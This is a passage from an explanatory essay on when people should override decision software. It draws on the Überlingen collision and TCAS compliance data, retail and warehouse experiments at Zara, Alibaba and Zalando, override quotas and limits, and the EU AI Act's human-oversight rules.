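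On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were flying towards the same point near Überlingen, in southern Germany, at the same height. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute before the collision in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). At 21:34:49 the air traffic controller in Zurich told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, as its crew began to descend, the onboard collision avoidance system (TCAS) instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

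The Boeing's crew followed their advisory to descend. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that the system's advisory was to climb. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who did not know about either advisory, repeated his instruction. Both aircraft descended until they collided at 21:35:32, killing all 71 people on board.

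The crew had reasons to trust the controller. They had seen the other aircraft, and he had mentioned it. Their operations manual described air traffic control as the highest priority in avoiding collisions, although their rules also prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory. But he had worse information than they could have known. He was working alone at two workstations and on two radio frequencies. Maintenance had disabled his visual conflict warning, and his direct telephone lines were out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by phone. He gave the crew the wrong direction for the Boeing and did not hear its pilots report that they were descending.

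Even a controller with perfect information would have faced a coordination problem. The table shows the vertical distance between two aircraft after 20 seconds if they start at the same height and each climbs at 1,500 feet a minute, descends at that rate or stays level.

| | Second aircraft descends | Second aircraft stays level | Second aircraft climbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First aircraft climbs | 1,000 feet | 500 feet | 0 |
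| First aircraft stays level | 500 feet | 0 | 500 feet |
| First aircraft descends | 0 | 500 feet | 1,000 feet |

A TCAS advisory is valuable largely because each crew can expect the other to follow its half. If both crews do the opposite of what TCAS advises, they end up just as far apart as if both had obeyed, but if only one does, the aircraft can collide. A pilot with a better idea than the advisory therefore gains little from it unless the other pilot has the same idea, and they have no time to coordinate.

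Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow an advisory whatever air traffic control says. The European rule, as given in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, now requires this unless obeying would put the aircraft in danger. The system also has limits. *AIRHILT* (2025), which describes a test facility for AI warnings in air traffic, notes that TCAS is designed not to issue these advisories at low altitude, so it cannot resolve a conflict on a runway.

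Seeing the other aircraft is not enough to justify an override. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, warned that crews may read their manuals as allowing them to disregard an advisory based on what they see, and that the rule to follow advisories applies in clear weather too. A pilot may be watching a different aircraft from the one that triggered the advisory. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's commander had the right aircraft in sight, but the investigators concluded that darkness and a closing speed of over 700 knots made it impossible to avoid the aircraft by eye.

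### How often pilots follow the advisory

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) measured how often pilots depart from advisories, which a single accident cannot show. They used 12 months of radar data covering more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. They examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, excluding one type that they could not assess. Their results depend heavily on what counts as following an advisory.

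| Pilot's response after eight seconds | Strict method | Method that allows for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not separated | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The strict method compares the aircraft's vertical speed with the required speed. The other method allows the pilot five seconds to react and accounts for how quickly an aircraft can change its vertical speed. About two-thirds of the advisories were instructions to level off. An aircraft that is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when its crew hears "level off" may still be climbing eight seconds later, and the strict method counts that as flying the opposite way. Nearly all the crews that appeared to defy an advisory were therefore complying slowly. A company that measures adherence to its own software could also mistake slow compliance for defiance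 if it sets too short a deadline.

Even by the more generous figure, pilots did not respond fully correctly to almost half the advisories. Airline crews did best, at 59%, compared with 40% for business aircraft. Lack of practice may explain some of the shortfall. *TCAS RA Survey* reports that training includes the more demanding advisories, such as those that send an aircraft through the other's altitude, only about 30% of the time. Michalski and Drozdowski did not study the pilots' reasons, so their figures do not separate deliberate overrides from late or clumsy attempts to obey.

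Following the advisory seems to have helped when it called for a climb or a descent. In close encounters, pilots who followed a "climb" advisory passed the other aircraft with an average vertical separation of 625 feet, compared with 297 feet for those who did not respond, but these averages come from only two and 17 encounters, respectively. The pattern for "level off" advisories was unclear, partly because the aircraft may pass each other long after the advisory. Michalski and Drozdowski point out that a full assessment would need an estimate of the distance without TCAS, a counterfactual that is usually missing.

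In 84% of the encounters, only one aircraft received an advisory, so most could not have involved a clash between two sets of instructions like the one at Überlingen. This weakens the coordination argument for following advisories in the typical case, but it does not give pilots a good reason to override, because they cannot tell in time which kind of encounter they are in.

Manufacturers have started to make advisories easier to follow. Airbus describes one function that uses the autopilot and flight director to help crews fly the advisory, and another that reduces the number of advisories in crowded airspace. The second may matter as much as the first if pilots have learned to expect unnecessary alerts, as the pipeline controllers had.

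### Time, information and conflict

| Setting | Time to decide | What the person may know | How overrides conflict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's grid | Minutes to a day | Weather, plants that are off schedule | They use the same spare power | Annual statistics |
| Southwest's crews | Hours, for a mass of linked changes | Where crews are, once staff find out | They need the same crews | One incident |
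| Train dispatching | Minutes | Faults that drivers report | They can block a line | Invented examples |
| Collision avoidance | Seconds | Little about the other crew's next move | One crew obeys while the other does the opposite | Compliance statistics and one accident |

The safety of an override depends on how much time there is for each decision, given everything else that decision affects, so more total time does not necessarily make overriding safer. Southwest's schedulers had too little time even with days, while five minutes may be plenty for a train dispatcher because only a few trains are involved.

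Where there is time, the person should usually enter the new fact into the software and let it recalculate, as a dispatcher does with the delay from the jammed door. The software can then use what only that person knew, and everyone gets the updated plan. This requires software that accepts such facts and staff who can enter them quickly enough. Operators can also abuse it by entering false facts, such as 1,400 MW of demand that nobody expects, to get something else, such as a reserve. The software should have a separate input for reserves, so that others can see how much operators asked for and what it cost.

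When there is no time to recalculate, people need to know beforehand which instruction to follow. The Tupolev's crew received two conflicting instructions and had only seconds to choose between them. Earlier warnings could return some of these decisions to people. The assistant that *AIRHILT* is designed to test would combine camera images, radio calls and surveillance data to flag a conflict before TCAS has to act. With two minutes' warning instead of 43 seconds, a controller could separate the aircraft while both crews were still following the same plan.

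## Allowing overrides only in selected cases

The third view is that a company should allow overrides only in some cases, provided someone can tell beforehand which overrides are likely to help. In the car-parts retailer's experiment, overrides helped with new parts but reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. If new parts account for 5% of profits, allowing overrides only on those parts would have raised total profits by a little over 1%.

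A selective rule would thus have beaten full discretion by about seven percentage points, but it would have beaten enforcement by only one. A company could easily lose that one point by sorting its cases badly, so the case for selective overrides depends on how well the company sorts them.

### Sorting by product

The simplest method is to decide product by product. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues tested human price changes at Zalando, an online fashion retailer. Their first experiment suggested that the changes could worsen results, and that Zalando should block them for products where it expected the algorithm to do particularly well.

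Researchers disagree about which products benefit from overrides. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by overriding selectively when there was little past data or the environment was very uncertain. But in the field experiment by Revilla and colleagues, which covered about 1,888 products, intervention helped most when uncertainty was low. The two groups may mean different things by uncertainty. A manager may know something about a new competitor, but nobody knows whether 12 or 17 people will buy soup on Thursday. Giving managers more freedom whenever uncertainty is high could therefore be right when they have relevant knowledge but wrong when demand varies randomly.

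The retail summary also reports that overrides did harm when managers were under pressure from stakeholders or had the wrong incentives. A company could therefore sort overrides by who wants them. For example, it could refuse an increase that a planner makes just after a call from the sales department, unless the planner can show a signed order.

A disruption can put products in the wrong category. Under the car-parts rule, buyers could override recommendations for new parts but not for brake pads that had sold steadily for ten years. If the port that handles those brake pads closes, the rule still prevents buyers from overriding the recommendations. Someone has to notice and move the brake pads to the category that allows overrides, which is a decision to override the software.

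### Limits on size

A company can also let managers change any recommendation, but only slightly. Amazon's plans for its warehouses included such a limit. The best-known evidence for these limits comes from *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), in which people predicted how 20 high school students had ranked on a maths test. Participants could use a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

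In the first experiment, with 288 participants, only 32% of those who would have to accept the model's forecasts unchanged chose to use it, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. Participants who could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors, because more of them used the model.

In the second experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues varied the limit among 816 people online.

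| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

People cared about having some control but hardly about how much, and they did not use all the control they had. In a third experiment, people were about as satisfied with a limited right to adjust forecasts as with an unlimited one, and the limit led to more accurate forecasts in a later round. Simmons told Knowledge at Wharton that people's adjustments made the forecasts worse and that a tight limit kept the harm small.

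These experiments show that a small amount of discretion can persuade people to accept an algorithm, but not that limiting the size of overrides separates good ones from bad ones. Participants had no information beyond the nine facts about each student that the model used. In such a setting, a company that can enforce the algorithm's use would get even better forecasts by allowing no changes. The limit is more useful where enforcement leads people to cheat, as when Amazon's managers edited time records.

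When managers have private information, a limit on the size of overrides may block useful ones. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues found that large adjustments to supply-chain forecasts tended to help more, while small ones often did harm. A 10% limit would allow all the small adjustments but prevent a planner from responding fully to news that a customer is cancelling half its orders. The companies in that research might have done better with a *minimum* size, though planners who wanted to look busy could have got around it by making larger adjustments.

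The problem gets worse in a disruption. Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 and the manager may change this by at most 10.

| Situation | Actual demand | Manager's own forecast | Error without a limit | Error with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False rumour in a normal week | 100 | 130 | 30 | 10 |
| First day of a lockdown | 300 | 250 | 50 | 190 |

The limit reduces the error by 20 for each false rumour and increases it by 140 on the first day of the lockdown, so one such day cancels the benefit from seven rumours. Even a manager who was only roughly right about the lockdown would have made a much smaller error than the limit allowed.

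A limit that adjusts itself solves part of this problem. The company could let managers change a forecast by up to two standard deviations of its recent errors, estimated in the same way as adaptive safety stock. If the standard deviation is normally 10, the limit is 20. Under exponential smoothing with β = 0.5, a miss of 200 on the first day raises the standard deviation to about 142 and the limit to 283, so the manager can enter 250 the next morning. But if the shop runs out after selling 150, the software records a miss of only 50 and raises the limit to 72. The limit is also still 20 on the first day, when the manager's news is most useful.

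For this reason, a limit makes more sense as a threshold for review than as a barrier. The manager could make small changes alone, but larger ones would need a stated reason and a colleague's approval within the hour. This takes some time but still allows large corrections.

### Limits on number

A company could limit how often managers override recommendations instead of how much they may change them. In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, 73% of participants chose the model when they could change 10 of its 20 forecasts by any amount, nearly as many as when the size of each change was limited. This limit allows large corrections and gives managers a reason to save their overrides for cases that matter.

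Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out in *Budgeting Discretion* how someone should use a fixed number of overrides. In their public-services setting, a caseworker decides which homeless households get scarce places in transitional housing. The standard rule gives a place to the household in greatest need, but another household may benefit more from it. The caseworker knows how much an override would gain today but not what cases will come later.

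Write V(τ, k) for the best expected total result with τ periods and k overrides left. The caseworker should use an override now if:

gain now ≥ V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

A manager with a limited number of overrides should use one only when the gain exceeds what the override would be worth if saved. Suppose a manager has one override for three days. Each day, overriding has a 50% chance of gaining nothing, a 40% chance of gaining 20 and a 10% chance of gaining 100. An override saved for the last day is worth 18 on average (0.4 × 20 + 0.1 × 100), so the manager should take a gain of 20 on the second day. The manager should let a gain of 20 go on the first day, because a saved override would then have two chances at the gain of 100 and be worth 27 on average.

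Multiplying all the gains by ten would also multiply the value of waiting by ten, so the manager would make the same choices. Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of distributions, how often the best decision-maker overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of gains and not on their size. The manager should wait if a few cases matter far more than the rest, but should use the override at the first opportunity if every worthwhile override gains about the same, since waiting then gains nothing.

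The researchers also examined placements in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers had no algorithm at the time, so they fitted a small decision tree to the placements and counted every placement that differed from the tree's prediction as an override. Caseworkers were less likely to hold back a place in transitional housing when more households had recently left it; a typical increase in departures was associated with 19% lower odds. The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than between Tuesday and Friday.

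This fits the idea that people treat overrides as scarce, but it only weakly supports imposing a quota. The caseworkers had no fixed number of overrides, and the data do not show whether the overrides helped anyone. Pokharel and colleagues point out that the Monday pattern may come from staffing or from households that waited over the weekend.

Their model also assumes that gains are independent across periods and always follow the same distribution. But in a disruption, many valuable overrides come at once. In the earlier "broken legs" example, a shock raised the share of real exceptions from 1% to 20% of orders, and unlimited overrides gained 11,400 per 1,000 orders. A quota of ten overrides, one for each exception in quiet times, would have limited the gain to 700, and a manager who had used nine before the port closed would have had only one left.

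The company could grant more overrides when it declares an emergency. The model allows for extra overrides that come at random, but not for ones that come exactly when the gains are large. A manager who expects extra overrides in an emergency would use overrides more freely beforehand, which would weaken the quota in normal times too. The company would also have to decide who declares the emergency, and how soon.

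### Predicting what packers will do

A company can change the recommendations that people are likely to reject, without restricting their right to override. In *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried this in Alibaba's warehouses, where packers receive instructions from an algorithm on which box to use for each order and how to arrange the items. Packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages.

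The algorithm did not account for items that fold or squash, such as coats and cushions. Packers who did could sometimes use a smaller box than it recommended. Others switched to a larger box because the recommended arrangement was too hard to follow or too much trouble. They lost time trying the recommended box first or fetching a larger one.

Sun and colleagues trained a program to predict which orders packers would move to a larger box, and changed the algorithm to recommend a larger box for those orders from the start. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the new algorithm. Among the orders the program picked out, packers switched to a larger box 23.8% of the time under the new algorithm and 29.5% under the old one, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

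The reduction in packing time matters more than the reduction in overrides, because an algorithm can always reduce overrides by recommending whatever people were going to do anyway. Under the old algorithm, packers did not switch to a larger box for about 70 of every 100 targeted orders, so many of those orders now get a bigger box than they need, which uses more cardboard. *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020) reports that the time saved is worth more than the extra material, and that the new algorithm could save Alibaba over $2.6 million a year.

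Better predictions would waste fewer boxes. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* reports that the program targeted orders with more than a 50% predicted chance of an override. The actual rate of switching was 29.5%, so the predictions seem to have been much too high, although the targeted orders were far more likely than average to be overridden.

The program learns from packers' past behaviour, which can change as abruptly as demand. If a warehouse doubles its staff in a lockdown, the recruits will struggle with orders that experienced packers find easy, and the program will not be able to predict which orders those are. It may also recommend larger boxes just as they run short. But a wrong prediction does limited damage here, because the packer can still choose another box.

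### Advice for people who follow only some of it

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, take the idea further. Most software calculates the best plan on the assumption that people will carry it out in full. Their method, adherence-aware optimisation, assumes instead that at each step a person follows the recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does what they have always done:

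actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual policy

This can make good advice harmful. Suppose a shop always buys from a local supplier. The software recommends a foreign one, which saves 10, and a week later it recommends reordering early because foreign deliveries take longer. A manager who accepts the first recommendation but then reorders at the usual time runs out of stock and loses 100. If the manager follows each recommendation with probability θ, the average gain from the plan is:

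θ × [10 − 100 × (1 − θ)]

| Chance of following each recommendation | Average gain |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | −20 |
| 80% | −8 |
| 90% | 0 |
| 95% | about 5 |
| 100% | 10 |

A manager who follows four out of five recommendations does worse than one who ignores them all. If adherence is below 90%, the software should recommend the local supplier, even though the foreign one is better for a manager who reliably reorders early. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the loss from ignoring partial adherence can be arbitrarily large. If its assumptions hold, their method does no worse than the usual policy, because it can always recommend that policy.

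Using the method requires knowing how often people depart from the advice, though not why, and that rate can change after a shock. If adherence falls from 95% to 70% because managers stop trusting the software, the foreign supplier goes from an average gain of about 5 to a loss of 14. The usual policy may change at the same time, for example if nervous managers start ordering early without being told. So far, only proofs and simulations support the method, not trials in companies.

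McLaughlin and Spiess design advice around what people already do well. In their hypothetical hiring task, participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had data only on the applicant's personality type. Everyone knew that all the engineers were good, but sales and communications applicants were harder to judge.

Suppose that ten applicants share a personality type. Four are engineers, all good, and two of the other six are good. An algorithm working alone should recommend hiring all ten, and would be right about six of them. But a participant will hire the engineers whatever the algorithm recommends, so its advice only affects the other six. Advice not to hire them is right four times, while advice to hire them is right twice. If the algorithm recommends hiring none of the ten and the participant overrides it for the engineers, together they make the right decision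 on eight.

In the experiment, participants made the correct decision 69.5% of the time without advice, 76.2% with the algorithm that would have been best on its own, and 81.6% with the algorithm that left the engineers to them. They departed from the second algorithm's advice more often, in 25.6% of decisions compared with 19.7% for the first, so a company that judged the algorithms by adherence would have picked the one that led to fewer correct decisions.

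McLaughlin and Spiess also tested algorithms that gave no recommendation for some personality types, leaving participants to decide for themselves. A perfectly rational user would have done best of all with the more elaborate of these, but participants using it were right 80.1% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from 81.6%. They may have found it too complicated.

The designers knew exactly how good each group of applicants was and what participants could see, but a retailer would have to estimate both from past decisions. Such advice also becomes dangerous if people lose the knowledge it relies on. In the example, an algorithm that advises against all ten applicants is useful only while the participant can recognise the engineers. If a store manager who knows which products to exempt from the software's advice leaves during a crisis, the replacement may follow the advice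 for every product.

### What Zara showed its managers

Some overrides are bad because the manager is pursuing the wrong goal, and a company may be able to prevent them by changing what the manager sees. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied this at the fashion retailer Zara, where software recommended price cuts for clearance sales and managers decided whether to adopt them. IESE Business School reports that managers who followed the recommendations in a pilot increased clearance revenue by almost 6%. Zara then introduced the software worldwide, and managers started to ignore it.

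Their overrides suggested that they paid more attention to stock and units sold than to revenue. This can mislead them. Suppose a shop has 100 coats. It will sell 60 this week at 50 euros, or 80 at 35 euros, and any coats left over will go for 10 euros each. A manager who focuses on stock will choose the lower price because it sells more coats, even though it brings in 3,000 euros in total, compared with 3,400 at the higher price.

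Zara made two changes to the software's display so that managers would notice revenue and could interpret the figures more easily, but the calculation behind the recommendations stayed the same. Adherence rose, most clearly among the managers who had ignored the software most, according to IESE Business School. It rose only slightly in countries where Zara owned the stores because, according to UCLA Anderson Review, managers there had already begun to consider the revenue measure before it appeared in the software. This difference supports the researchers' explanation, since a new figure should have less effect on people who already use it.

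Higher adherence helps only if the recommended prices are better than those managers would have set. The pilot suggests that they were better in ordinary sales. In a lockdown, revenue would collapse whatever price a manager chose, and a comparison with last year would make every decision look bad. Managers could then learn nothing, or the wrong lesson, from the display until Zara gave them a more suitable comparison, such as similar stores under the same restrictions.

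### Letting the algorithm weigh what the manager knows

A manager can also contribute before the software makes its recommendation. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) proposes asking people to report only an adjustment for their private information. The algorithm can then use that adjustment as an input and learn from past adjustments how much weight to give it.

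Take the manager who thinks a street festival will add 60 customers when it really adds 20. If this manager's past adjustments were also three times too large, the algorithm can learn to count a third of each:

forecast = 100 + ⅓ × 60 = 120

The manager's information now improves the forecast instead of making it worse. Ibrahim and colleagues prove that if people are perfectly consistent, asking them for an adjustment has no advantage over asking for a complete forecast. The advantage also shrinks as people become more erratic about their private information, since the answers to both questions then contain the same noise. Their experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

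After a shock, the learned weight can cut a correct adjustment, just as a size limit can. If the manager hears that the road to the shop will close tomorrow and correctly expects sales to fall by 90, the algorithm will subtract only 30, because the manager exaggerated about festivals in the past. The company could learn a separate weight for each reason, but it will have no past road closures to learn from. The manager then needs a way to enter the new forecast directly.

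Fixed ordering rules, such as the base-stock targets in Alibaba's DeepStock, raise a similar question about where the manager should intervene. Suppose a company has a target of 500 units, with 50 on the shelf and 450 on a ship that cannot unload because the port has closed. The program orders nothing because it counts the 450 units on the ship toward the target.

A manager could override that order, but would have to do so again every day after that. If the manager instead removes the 450 from the stock on order and blocks the closed route, the program orders 450 from another supplier and continues to order correctly. If the ship does unload after all, the company will have 450 units too many, which is a smaller problem for tinned food than for fruit.

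### What European law requires

For some systems, the law restricts how far a company may limit overrides. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the developers of "high-risk" AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and guard against relying on it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output "in any particular situation", and to stop the system safely. The Act requires these abilities as far as they are appropriate and proportionate. Under Article 26, the company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

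For critical infrastructure, the high-risk list covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's introduction explains that a safety component protects people or the infrastructure itself but is not needed for the infrastructure to work, such as water-pressure monitoring software or fire alarm controls in data centres. A program that only picks the cheapest power stations would probably not qualify. Aircraft and railways mostly come under their own safety laws, so Article 14 does not conflict with the rule that pilots must follow a collision-avoidance advisory.

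These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list, including critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Once the duties apply, a strict limit on the size or number of overrides would be hard to defend for a covered system. If a water company let its operators change the output of safety software by at most 10%, or only five times a month, they could not override it in every situation. The company could still improve the advice, change the display or ask operators for information beforehand, since none of these takes the final decision away from operators. It could probably also reserve the right to override for a trained supervisor,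 because the Act requires capable people to have that power, not everyone in the control room. But the supervisor would have to be on duty and reachable when an alarm goes off.
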